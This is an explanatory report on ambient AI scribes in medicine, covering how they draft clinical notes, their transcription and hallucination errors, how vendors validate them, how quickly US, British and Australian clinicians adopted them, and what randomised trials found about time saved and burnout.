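# How Quickly AI Scribes Entered Clinical Practice

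## What is an ambient AI scribe, and what did it replace?

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and uses speech recognition and a language model to draft the clinical note, the written account of the visit that goes into the patient's file. The doctor, nurse or other clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft. "Ambient" means that the software works from the ordinary conversation in the room, so nobody has to dictate. By early 2025 US health systems were putting about 60 such products into practice, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). The report drew on a taskforce of hospital executives, investors and several of the vendors.

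### Why the note matters, and how clinicians used to write it

Several people rely on a clinical note for different purposes. The next clinician, who may never have met the patient, needs to know which medicines the patient takes, what the last doctor suspected and what remains to be done. Billing staff use the note to assign a code, which in the United States largely sets the payment. Visits are also weighted in work relative value units (wRVUs), the US measure of physician output. A simple office visit of about 15 minutes counts for 1.30 wRVUs and a complex one of about 45 minutes for 2.80, according to *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026). Physicians' bonuses often depend on their total wRVUs. A chronic illness that the doctor discussed but didn't write down cannot support the higher code, so a more detailed note can increase payment. If treatment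 goes wrong, lawyers and expert witnesses may read the note years later as the main account of what the doctor knew and did.

For most of the last century, doctors wrote notes by hand or dictated them after the visit for a typist to transcribe. Speech recognition later took over much of the typist's work, but doctors still had to compose the note aloud. Then hospitals moved to the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system where clinicians write notes and keep patients' records, and doctors had to do much of the typing themselves. Templates made this faster by letting them insert the text of a complete normal physical examination with a few keystrokes, but they also made it possible for a note to describe an examination nobody did. Some practices hired human scribes to type the notes while sitting in the room or listening remotely.

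None of this removed the burden. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reported that physicians spend nearly two hours in the EHR for every hour with patients, and that one in five spend at least eight hours a week in it outside working hours. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described the result in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*: "we all became very grumpy, overworked data scribes."

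The ambient scribe is closest to the human scribe, but it works only from sound. A human scribe in the room can also see the examination and ask about a word she missed.

### One visit, step by step

Typically, the patient gives verbal consent at the start of the visit and the clinician starts a recording on a phone, but practice varies in the details. At Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach, staff tell patients when the tool is on, and patients may decline at any point (Pennic, 2026, *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*).

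Recording changes how the doctor talks. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now has to speak her examination findings aloud or the scribe will not document them. When she listens to the artery under a patient's jaw, she might say that she hears no "bruit", a murmur that can indicate narrowed arteries. Some of her patients like this. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon and chief AI officer at Fairview Health Services in Minneapolis, is warier. She said a running commentary can frighten people during an uncomfortable examination, so she remembers her findings and records them afterwards.

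Products differ in what they do with the audio next. The most detailed public account concerns the scribe made by Abridge, a company founded in 2018. Aslim and colleagues studied it in an academic health network of six hospitals.

Speech recognition first turns the audio into a verbatim transcript. The usual measure of quality at this step is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words substituted} + \text{words dropped} + \text{words added}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

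Abridge's word error rate is 12.7%, or about one error for every eight words spoken. That sounds worse than it is, because a dropped "um" counts as much as a dropped drug name. Medical term recall, the share of spoken medical terms that appear correctly in the transcript, is more informative. Abridge reports a recall of 97.0%, which means missing about one medical term in 30 on average. On the same test, Google's medical speech recogniser had a word error rate of 16.6% and a recall of 96.4%, so Abridge leads clearly on words overall but only slightly on medical terms. Its lead is reportedly much larger on the names of new medicines, where it makes 83% fewer errors than Google's system, though that figure comes without an absolute error rate.

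All of these numbers come from internal benchmarks run by Abridge, the vendor. Aslim and colleagues report them but did not test the system's accuracy themselves.

A language model then drafts the note from the transcript, leaving out small talk and sorting the rest into the standard sections: history of the present illness, physical exam, and assessment and plan. It also uses information from the EHR, including notes from earlier visits and existing diagnoses. This helps when a patient refers to "the usual pills", but it can also carry old mistakes in the record into the new draft.

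While the scribe drafts the note, a second set of programs, which Abridge calls guardrails, compares the draft's claims with the transcript. Simple rules handle well-defined failures, and trained models handle subtler ones. The guardrails grade each flagged claim on how well the transcript supports it, from direct support through reasonable and questionable inference to contradiction, and on whether the clinical harm it could do if left uncorrected is minimal, moderate or major. An automated system then rewrites the claim, deletes it, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In Abridge's internal tests, its detection model caught 97% of invented claims, against 82% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A buyer would also want to know how often the guardrails flag true claims, since deleting a correct sentence leaves a gap in the note.

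The clinician now sees the draft beside the transcript. She can highlight any passage of the note to see the transcript text it came from, a feature Abridge calls Linked Evidence. She can edit the note but not the transcript. When she signs the note, that version enters the record and she is responsible for it.

The last step is deleting the audio and transcript. The network in the study does this after 30 days, and other Abridge customers set other periods. The signed note is then the only remaining account of what people said, which matters if a patient sues.

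### Three errors in one short note

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A patient tells her doctor: "I take the hydroxyzine at night for the itching, and it helps. I stopped the lisinopril ten days ago because of the cough. Oh, and I've been getting dizzy when I stand up." The doctor replies: "That cough is common with lisinopril. We'll leave it off and start losartan, 50 milligrams once a day. Come back in a month." The software produces this draft:

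> Itching, relieved by hydralazine at bedtime. Stopped lisinopril ten days ago because of cough. Denies chest pain. Plan: for hypertension, start losartan 50 mg once daily. Return in one month.

The dizziness is missing from the note. Leaving out something clinically relevant that somebody said in the visit is called an omission. This one matters because losartan lowers blood pressure and can make people dizzy when they stand, so in a month another doctor may blame the new drug for a symptom that came before it.

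"Denies chest pain" is a hallucination, something in the note that nobody said and nothing in the visit supports. (Abridge prefers the word "confabulation".) It is dangerous mainly because it looks ordinary. Thousands of genuine notes contain the same sentence, and a reader who sees it has less reason to ask about chest pain. The cases in the KFF Health News report are of the same kind, such as a referral to a neurologist or a follow-up in two weeks that the doctor never mentioned. Nobody said "hypertension" either, but it follows from the drugs, so Abridge's scale would presumably class it as a reasonable inference. The line between reasonable and questionable inferences is a matter of judgement, which is one reason error counts from different studies are hard to compare.

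Another possible error is naming the wrong drug. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, sounds like hydralazine, which treats high blood pressure. If speech recognition confused the two, the mistake is already in the transcript.

The safeguards catch some of these errors better than others. Guardrails that compare the note with the transcript should do best on the chest pain, because nothing in the transcript supports it. They would miss "hydralazine" because the transcript contains the same wrong word, which is also what a doctor would see after following the link back to the transcript. The dizziness is even harder to catch because it was left out of the note, so there is no claim to check and no passage for the doctor to highlight. To catch it, the doctor has to remember the conversation or read the whole transcript, which uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

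### What counts as validation

Validation means independent evidence that a tool is accurate, works in practice and does not harm patients. Vendors and hospitals use the word more loosely, for at least three activities that answer different questions.

Bench tests score the software's output on recorded conversations. The word error rate and the guardrail figures come from tests like these. Before each release, Abridge also has licensed clinicians compare notes from the new and current models without knowing which is which. It uses a statistical method that lets the company stop early once the evidence is conclusive, without raising the risk of a false positive. These careful comparisons can show that the new model is better than the old one, but not that either is good enough. They also don't meet the definition's requirement of independence, because the company runs them itself.

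Trials in clinics give an AI scribe to some clinicians and not to others, then compare what happens to their time, their notes and ideally their patients. The best trials assign clinicians at random. Aslim and colleagues used a weaker but still useful design. Their network gave physicians access in stages between May 2024 and November 2025, so they could compare physicians who already had the scribe with those still waiting for it. They measured use, documentation time and billed output, but did not check whether the notes were accurate.

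To monitor its scribe in ordinary use, Abridge first releases each new model to a small group of trained early adopters and uses their feedback to decide whether to release it more widely. It then collects comments and ratings of up to five stars from all users. Only about 8% of the scribe's notes at the network received a rating. Doctors can rate only what they notice, so a note with an omission they missed may well get five stars. Abridge's models do not update automatically from physicians' edits, and every change requires clinicians' involvement and a formal evaluation.

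### The products and their link to the record

A scribe is of little use if the doctor has to copy its text into the EHR by hand, and much of the competition between vendors is over that step. KLAS, a firm that surveys health-technology customers, distinguishes AI tools built into the EHR from outside products embedded in it and outside products that run separately. Abridge sells both kinds of outside product. With one, the doctor records the visit in Abridge's own app, reviews the note on its website, and sends it to the chart through text shortcuts or copies it over section by section. With the other, called Abridge Inside, the doctor records the visit and reviews and signs the note within the software of Epic, the largest US EHR vendor.

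Microsoft's DAX (Dragon Ambient Experience) Copilot also works inside Epic. Vanderbilt University Medical Center scheduled its launch for January 2025, starting with outpatient clinics and emergency departments (VUMC News, *Ambient AI technology for clinical documentation launching at VUMC*, 2024). Healthcare Dive noted that Ambience is another well-funded start-up in the market, and Nabla, Suki and DeepScribe also sell scribes. Scribes can work with other record systems too. Abridge has won a place on a $775.7 million Department of Veterans Affairs contract for work across both the department's old record system, VistA, and its replacement (Pennic, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, 2026). Oracle Health and MEDITECH, two of Epic's rivals, have built their own voice tools.

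The bigger change came in August 2025, when Epic, which holds 43.7% of the US market for hospital record systems, announced its own scribe. Epic's mobile apps do the recording and Microsoft supplies the transcription technology, a spokesperson told Digital Health News (*Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool*, 2025). Microsoft therefore both supplies Epic's scribe and competes with it.

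Epic released its AI scribe in February 2026 as AI Charting, though it is now usually called Chart with Art. Epic's head of the project told TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) that at least seven organisations were using it then. The tool drafts the note and queues up orders, such as prescriptions, for the clinician to approve. In March, Houston Methodist became the first hospital to use it for nursing notes. By August, the nursing version was live at 11 health systems and the tool as a whole covered more than 70 specialties, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). As of late 2026, Epic's scribe is in general release but has a much shorter record than Abridge's or Microsoft's.

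A hospital that already runs Epic can use Epic's scribe without connecting a second system, while Abridge and Microsoft have to sell many of the same hospitals a product that works inside a competitor's software. Being part of the record system also makes it easier for Epic to use the conversation for more than the note. Its scribe already proposes orders, and more than 200 organisations use a separate Epic tool to automate billing codes for professional services. The Peterson Health Technology Institute found many other scribe vendors moving into coding as well. If the conversation in the invented visit above were used for more than the note, "hydralazine" might also appear in a list of refills.

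## How fast did the tools spread?

Large US pilots of scribes based on language models began in autumn 2023. By mid-2025, about three-quarters of US general hospitals reported using ambient documentation somewhere, and by early 2026, about three in ten US physicians used AI to help write their notes. The software handled a much smaller share of visits. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, it drafted about one in five visit notes roughly ten weeks after launch.

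Much of the confusion about adoption comes from mixing up four measures. Purchase means that a hospital has a scribe, even if only one clinic uses it. Access means that a clinician may use it. Active use means that a clinician does use it, which hospitals usually define as recording at least one visit in the past month. Share of visits is the fraction of all visits in which the scribe drafts the note. A hospital can count as having adopted a scribe by the purchase measure even if the scribe drafts notes for only 5% of visits.

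The share of visits in which clinicians use an AI scribe is the adoption measure with the least data, but it is the best guide to how much of the medical record now starts as AI text, and so to how many patients an error could reach. Some of the benefits may also depend on it. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a 2026 paper on the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, cites evidence that they grow as clinicians use the tool in a larger share of eligible visits.

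### Most hospitals had one within two years

The Permanente Medical Group, which treats Kaiser Permanente's members in Northern California, ran one of the first large pilots, starting in October 2023. Over ten weeks, more than 3,400 physicians used a scribe during more than 303,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes fall short, per Kaiser Permanente study*. Kaiser ran another ten-week pilot in early 2024 and then extended the technology to all eight of its regions, according to its *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*. The wider rollout, with Abridge's scribe, started on 15 August 2024 and covered 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices, beginning with family medicine, internal medicine and some specialties. *Why Kaiser Permanente went all in on generative AI* (Bruce, 2024) quotes a Kaiser veteran of over 20 years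 who called it the fastest rollout of any technology in that time.

The first national figures date from the same summer. Between April and September 2024, the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked hospitals whether they used a large language model integrated into their EHR, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Nuance DAX as examples. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) weighted the answers of 2,174 hospitals to represent all nonfederal acute-care hospitals, and found that 31.5% already used such a model and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The 31.5% includes hospitals that used a language model only for something else, such as drafting replies to patients' messages, and leaves out hospitals whose scribe ran as a separate app, so it could overstate or understate scribe use.

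The AHA repeated the survey between April and October 2025, this time listing 16 specific uses. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 73% of 2,203 hospitals selected "ambient documentation of clinical encounters", making it the most common use of AI of any kind. About 77% used generative AI in some form. The paper compares this with 32% a year earlier and concludes that adoption more than doubled and far exceeded hospitals' plans.

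The 77% figure for 2025 includes models outside the EHR, while the 2024 figure counted only models inside it. Counting only models inside the EHR, the 2025 figure is 61%. Use of generative AI inside the EHR therefore nearly doubled in a year, which is very fast, but it ended only a little above the 56% expected from hospitals' own plans.

The 73% is best understood as the share of hospitals reporting that anyone there uses such a tool. A hospital where three volunteers are trying out a scribe counts the same as one that has given it to every doctor. The AHA sent the survey to chief executives and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's technology fill it in. The response rate was 55% among nonfederal acute-care hospitals.

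Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, used installation records instead of asking hospitals about scribes. Epic's marketplace for outside software listed 12 ambient products in June 2025. With Epic's permission, Yang and Graetz obtained the list of health systems that had installed or were installing at least one of these products. They matched hospitals to those systems, mainly by website address. Of the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic, 1,744 (62.6%) belonged to a system on the list. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations.

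This method counts every hospital in a system as soon as the system has started an installation, so it can credit a rural hospital with a scribe that only the flagship hospital in the city has switched on. It also misses products outside Epic's marketplace. And the 62.6% describes Epic hospitals only, a qualification that is easy to lose in a headline about "nearly two-thirds of hospitals". Against all 6,561 US hospitals in the study, the same count gives a much smaller number:

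$$\frac{1{,}744}{6{,}561} = 26.6\%$$

The 26.6% is a minimum, since every hospital without Epic is counted as having no scribe. The list of 6,561 hospitals is also broader than the AHA's 2024 survey population of 4,376 general acute-care hospitals, because it comes from Medicare's enrolment records, which include specialised institutions such as psychiatric hospitals.

Even so, the 62.6% and the 73% are hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing. Epic hospitals make up 53% of the hospitals in Richwine and colleagues' weighted sample. If 62.6% of them had a scribe, they would contribute about 33 of the 73 percentage points, and about 85% of the remaining hospitals would need a scribe to supply the other 40. That seems unlikely, because Richwine and colleagues also found that hospitals with other record systems were about 20 points less likely to use generative AI than similar hospitals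 with Epic. More likely, the AHA's tick-box captured small trials and stand-alone apps that Epic's list did not, and use grew somewhat after June.

At the other extreme, Yang and Graetz mention an earlier survey of health systems in which every respondent reported using ambient AI for documentation. Purchase figures for about the same period therefore range from 27% to 100%.

The published national hospital figures stop in October 2025, four months before Epic released its own built-in scribe, so they don't include any adoption that product has added. The vendors' customer lists kept growing in 2026. By July, more than 150 health systems were using Abridge's scribe, according to Aslim and colleagues.

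### What happened after doctors got access

The Permanente Medical Group has published the largest count of actual use. Kaiser Permanente reported that 7,260 of the group's physicians used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024. Uptake kept rising even though the group changed vendors between the 2023 pilot and the 2024 rollout, which suggests doctors wanted the function more than a particular brand. Users were more likely to work in mental health, emergency medicine or primary care, and least likely to work in infectious disease, obstetrics and gynaecology, or urology.

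The total averages about 355 visits per physician over as much as 15 months, but few physicians were near that average. Only 3,447 of them used the scribe in 100 or more visits. The other 3,813 used it in at most 99 visits each, or at most about 377,000 altogether. So the heavier users, a little under half of the physicians, must account for at least 85% of the 2.5 million visits, an average of at least 638 each. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) cites an even more uneven split from the Permanente data, with the top 30% of users accounting for 90% of use.

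Of the 102 adult and family medicine physicians who answered a Kaiser survey, 63% used the scribe in every in-person visit and another 29% in most of them. In the usage logs, however, more than half of all users recorded fewer than 100 visits in over a year. Part of the gap reflects the departments surveyed, which were among the most enthusiastic. The rest probably arose because frequent users were more likely to respond. Kaiser's announcement does not give the total number of visits in the period, so the 2.5 million cannot be expressed as a share of all visits.

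Vanderbilt's medical centre began with a pilot of ten clinicians in March 2024, which grew to about 90. On 15 January 2025, it switched on Microsoft's DAX for more than 2,400 clinicians at once (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*).

The scribe launched in one day with few obstacles. Clinicians recorded visits on an iPhone or iPad through the Epic app, and a website with a short video replaced compulsory training. The team also held 12 webinars and 3 sessions on customising notes, which drew 25 people in total. Clinicians filed only 34 help-desk tickets about the scribe in the first three months of the year.

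The scribe had 233 users on launch day and passed 1,000 by the end of February. All clinicians had access, and by 31 March, 1,223 of them (about 51%) had tried it and 1,032 (about 43%) had used it in the previous 30 days. In the last week of March, 20.1% of outpatient and emergency visit notes included text from the scribe, up from 4.2% in the week before launch. If the active users wrote a proportional share of all notes, they used the scribe for a little under half of their own.

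Growth in active users had nearly levelled off by then, and Wright and colleagues collected the reasons more clinicians weren't using the tool. Some had Android phones, which the tool did not support, and some hadn't heard of it. Others tried it and found that editing the draft took longer than their old method. Some were used to copying forward the previous note, which the scribe could not do, and some thought it unsuited to patients with many problems.

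Wright and colleagues also point out that giving everyone a licence raises the number of people who use the tool but lowers the percentage. A hospital that gives a scribe to 200 volunteers can report 90% active use and still use it in far fewer visits than Vanderbilt did. We can therefore learn very little about a whole hospital from the rates of active use in small pilots.

Vanderbilt's share of notes gives a rough estimate of national use in 2025. If 26.6% of hospitals had a scribe and each used it as much as Vanderbilt did, scribes would have contributed to about 5% of visit notes. Using the survey's 73% instead gives about 15%. The true figure could lie outside this range. It would be higher because hospitals with scribes see more patients than those without, and lower because some hospitals were still installing the tool or trying it in one clinic. Many visits also take place in practices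 that no hospital owns. But unless Vanderbilt was very unusual, scribes contributed to a small minority of American visit notes even though most hospitals reported having them.

The most impressive adoption figures come from the health network in Aslim and colleagues' study, where 56% of physicians created a first AI note within a month of getting access and nearly all had done so within fourteen months. "Adoption" here means having ever made one AI note, so the rate doesn't fall when a doctor tries the scribe once and gives up. By a stricter measure, 71% of physicians with access used the scribe in an average month, and they produced an average of 29 notes, which a busy clinic can get through in a day or two. Primary care physicians eventually reached 80 to 100 notes a month, about four times as many as other specialists.

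The fourteen-month figure also rests on fewer physicians than the 1,868 the study covered from May 2024 to November 2025. The paper describes its 10,004 observations after access as patient encounters, but they are evidently physician-months, because the averages are monthly and the full sample of 35,492 is exactly 1,868 physicians times 19 months. The average physician therefore had access for only about five months. Only those who got it by about September 2024 could be observed fourteen months later, and these earliest recipients may not resemble the rest.

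Scribes can also produce more notes than doctors keep. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians kept the AI note in only 29% of sessions. Heavy use was also the exception in research covered in the next section, where only 32% of adopters used a scribe in at least half of their visits.

### How many doctors use one?

Surveys of individual doctors avoid counting a whole hospital as an adopter when only a few of its doctors use the tool, but they have other problems. The most widely quoted figure in 2026 was 81%, from the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February and asked which of 17 uses of AI they had incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, and another 9% were not sure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA adds the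 two together and labels the 81% "any awareness or use", but in its summary it reports that over 80% of respondents currently use AI in their work.

Most of this use has little to do with scribes. The most common purpose, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which needs only a chatbot. Only 28% used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. Neither category matches ambient scribes exactly, because both could include a doctor who types brief notes into a chatbot and asks it to write them up.

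Doximity, an online network for doctors that also offers AI tools, asked a narrower question about voice-based documentation tools such as ambient scribes. Among the physicians who responded, 20% used one in March and April 2025, and 29% did between November 2025 and January 2026. The two rounds included 3,151 members from 15 specialties, which did not include emergency medicine or general surgery. Doximity cautions that the results may not apply to physicians in general.

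The two surveys used different samples and wording but found rates of 28% and 29% in the same winter. This is some evidence that the true figure was near three in ten, although both surveys relied on volunteers, and doctors who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. That rate is compatible with the 73% figure for hospitals because many doctors don't work for a hospital (only 24% of the AMA's respondents gave one as their practice setting), and many who have a scribe available don't use it.

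| Share | Counted among | What counted | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1,342 physicians | Any of 17 uses of AI, or unsure | Jan–Feb 2026 | American Medical Association |
| 73% | 2,203 hospitals | Ambient documentation anywhere in the hospital | Apr–Oct 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| 62.6% | 2,784 hospitals with Epic | Health system had installed a scribe or was installing one | June 2025 | Yang and Graetz |
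| 43% | About 2,400 clinicians with access | Used the scribe in the past 30 days | March 2025 | Wright and colleagues |
| 29% | Doctors on a professional network | Voice-based documentation tool | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Doximity |
| 28% | 1,342 physicians | AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes | Jan–Feb 2026 | American Medical Association |
| 26.6% | All 6,561 hospitals | Same as 62.6%, with all other hospitals at zero | June 2025 | Calculated from Yang and Graetz |
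| 20.1% | All outpatient and emergency visit notes at Vanderbilt | Scribe contributed to the note | Last week of March 2025 | Wright and colleagues |

All of these numbers could appear in a news story under the words "AI scribe adoption", and the highest is four times the lowest.

### Britain, Australia and Canada

Two British surveys of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), conducted about a month apart, found very different rates of use. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 GPs between 7 and 27 August 2025 and found that 14% were using an ambient scribe and 39% intended to start soon. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs between 11 September and 7 October and found that 40% were using one and another 23% had stopped using one.

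Use is very unlikely to have tripled in a month. The respondents' age and sex do not explain the gap either. Derksen and colleagues' sample was younger and more male than the GP workforce, but age made no clear difference to use, and reweighting the sample by sex and role to match the workforce in England raised current use to 43%.

The surveys also recruited GPs differently. Blease and colleagues used a monthly survey on Doctors.net.uk, a network that about two-thirds of UK doctors belong to. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, which paid each GP £20. Paid panels can attract people who answer quickly and select too many options, and the products GPs named suggest this may have happened. About 5% of current users in the paid panel reported using DAX Copilot and another 5% DeepScribe, both mainly American products. Among Blease and colleagues' 141 users, none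 reported DAX and one reported DeepScribe. Blease and colleagues' lower figure for use looks safer, though it also came from volunteers and may be too high, because people who spend time on a doctors' website are probably keener on technology than average.

US hospitals typically buy a scribe and then try to persuade doctors to use it. Many British GPs started on their own, often with Heidi, the most popular product in both surveys, so active use could spread before an institution bought a scribe. In the paid panel, 63% of current users had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, while only 26% said their practice had commissioned it and 13% said the regional health body had. Current users in the paid panel reported using a scribe in 60% of consultations on average. Combined with the two estimates of current use, this average implies that GPs used a scribe in 8% to 24% of all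 consultations in autumn 2025, if users and non-users see similar numbers of patients.

Earlier British figures are sparse. In a February 2024 survey of 1,006 GPs, 20% used generative AI and 29% of those used it for documentation, or about 6% of the whole sample. Hospitals and practices in England have also started organised rollouts of scribes that work inside the record system. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a 2026 evaluation of one such rollout, reports that uptake was rapid but the technology was still at an early stage, and that doctors in different settings used it in very different ways.

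Australian surveys also disagree about how many GPs use scribes. In polls by the news site of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, the share of GPs using one rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025 (Wisbey, 2025). Another survey, of 1,535 GPs, found that only 18.7% personally used one in consultations, though about a third of the rest were seriously considering it. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* attributes the gap partly to differing definitions of "use", since a GP can work in a practice that has a scribe without using it herself.

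The higher number has stayed in use longer. Papers released by the Australian Department of Health (2026) give the college's estimate as 40% of GPs, without mentioning that it describes only the people who answered a poll. Canada seems to have no national survey comparable to the British and Australian ones.

### Faster than electronic records?

Electronic health records are the natural comparison, because the same AHA survey tracked them and the US government paid hospitals to adopt them. Hospitals received large federal incentives between 2011 and 2014 under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009. Richwine and colleagues conclude that generative AI has spread faster than electronic records did with those incentives.

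According to *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, a summary from ONC, the federal health technology office, hospital adoption of electronic health records (EHRs) rose from 9% in 2008 to 28% in 2011 and 59% in 2013, then jumped to 97% in 2014. The 2014 jump is mostly due to a change in definition, so the series needs adjusting before use. Through 2013, ONC counted hospitals with a "basic" EHR, which had to perform ten specific functions at the hospital's main site, such as storing physicians' notes and medication lists. From 2014 it counted hospitals with a "certified" EHR, meaning software that met federal technical requirements.

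Cardiovascular Business' *More than 75% of hospitals use EHR systems* (2015) reported that adoption on the older measure was 75.5% in 2014. It reached 84% in 2015. Basic records took about six years to go from 9% of hospitals to three-quarters, while ambient scribes went from the first large pilots to 73% in roughly two years.

The choice of definition mattered as much for electronic health records (EHRs) as it does for AI scribes. In 2011, only 28% of hospitals had a basic EHR, yet eWeek reported that 72% had a certified one. The federal brief behind these figures, ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), uses the certified measure for possession and the basic measure for adoption. A hospital could own software that met the federal requirements long before its doctors wrote their notes in it. The AHA's tick-box for ambient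 documentation is much closer to a measure of possession, and by that measure EHRs also looked widespread within two years of the 2009 law.

The difference in speed between scribes and electronic health records (EHRs) is much smaller among individual doctors than among hospitals. The share of US office-based physicians with a basic EHR rose from 22% in 2009 to 48% in 2013, with a gain of 8 percentage points in the best year. In Doximity's surveys, use of voice documentation tools rose 9 points in about nine months, or roughly 12 points a year. Scribes were therefore spreading among doctors perhaps one and a half times as fast as EHRs did in their best year before the measure changed, and without a subsidy.

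EHRs also required hospitals to change more than scribes did. An EHR replaced the paper chart, and staff on every ward had to learn a new way to order drugs, read results and write notes. A scribe is an app added to a phone, and a doctor who dislikes it can go back to typing the next day. Scribes spread quickly largely because hospitals already had EHRs. Vanderbilt could give 2,400 clinicians access to a scribe in one day only because it had installed Epic in 2017.

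## Do the tools save time and reduce burnout?

Ambient scribes save clinicians a modest amount of writing time, about 10% in the largest controlled study. Nobody has reliably shown that they reduce the time clinicians spend in the electronic health record outside scheduled work. Clinicians who get a scribe report less exhaustion, and randomised trials support this finding. The exhaustion results are harder to judge than the time savings, because clinicians fill in the questionnaires knowing whether they have the tool.

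Most of the figures below on clinicians' time come from EHR logs, which record how long each clinician is active in each part of the software. The best evidence comes from the two main randomised trials, which were published after the AHA's 2025 survey closed in October. In that survey, 73% of hospitals reported ambient documentation.

### The randomised trials

Paul Lukac, chief AI officer of the health system at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led the larger trial. UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes, and followed them from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reported the results on 26 November 2025.

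Physicians with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 1.8% to 17.2%. With DAX the difference was only 1.7%, which could easily be chance. According to HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits*, physicians with Nabla cut about 41 seconds from their time per note, while the control group cut 18 seconds without a scribe, a difference of about 23 seconds. The trial's physicians averaged about 34 visits a week, so Nabla saved each of them only about 13 minutes a week.

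One reason is that physicians recorded only 29.5% of visits with Nabla and 33.5% with DAX. Nabla saved about 78 seconds per recorded visit if its whole gain came from those visits.

The questionnaires showed more consistent gains. Relative to the control group, physicians' task load ratings fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla (on a scale from 0 to 400), and work exhaustion fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla (on a scale from 0 to 4). The confidence intervals for both Nabla results just reached zero. Scores on the Mini-Z, a broader questionnaire about burnout, stress and the workplace, improved by a little under 3 points in both groups (on a scale from 10 to 50). These were secondary outcomes, which the paper says need confirmation in larger trials at several centres. DAX improved the scores at least as much as Nabla did, even though it saved no measurable time.

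UCLA ran the trial to choose between the two tools, not to decide whether to buy a scribe. According to the trial's registry entry, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, UCLA expected to roll out the chosen tool system-wide in spring 2025, after the comparison.

The other main trial ran at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, from August 2024 to March 2025, and appeared in the December 2025 issue of *NEJM AI*. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes its design in detail. All 66 practitioners eventually got Abridge's scribe, but a random draw decided whether they got it in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial. This stepped-wedge design works like the staged rollout that Aslim and colleagues studied, except that chance sets the order. It suits a hospital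 that doesn't want to deny anyone the tool permanently.

The trial had two main outcomes, a professional fulfilment score and a burnout score that combines exhaustion with disengagement from other people. Testing two outcomes makes a "significant" result more likely to arise by chance, so the researchers split the usual 5% threshold into 2.5% for each. Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.62, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points with a P value of 0.04, which met the usual threshold but not the stricter one. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

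Practitioners also spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) a day on notes, a result that held when the researchers removed the most extreme observations. The after-hours saving was initially 30 minutes a day, but it shrank to about 11 minutes and lost statistical significance when they dropped the top 3% of observations. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* gives the daily saving in documentation time as 30 minutes, which matches the less robust after-hours figure rather than the 22 minutes for notes.

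UW Health's practitioners saved more time than UCLA's partly because they used the scribe much more, in a median of 71% of notes. To join the trial, they had to be willing to use the scribe, own an Apple device and see at least 20 patients a week. The trial therefore gives a fair estimate of the benefit to willing, busy users, which is probably larger than the average benefit across everyone with a licence.

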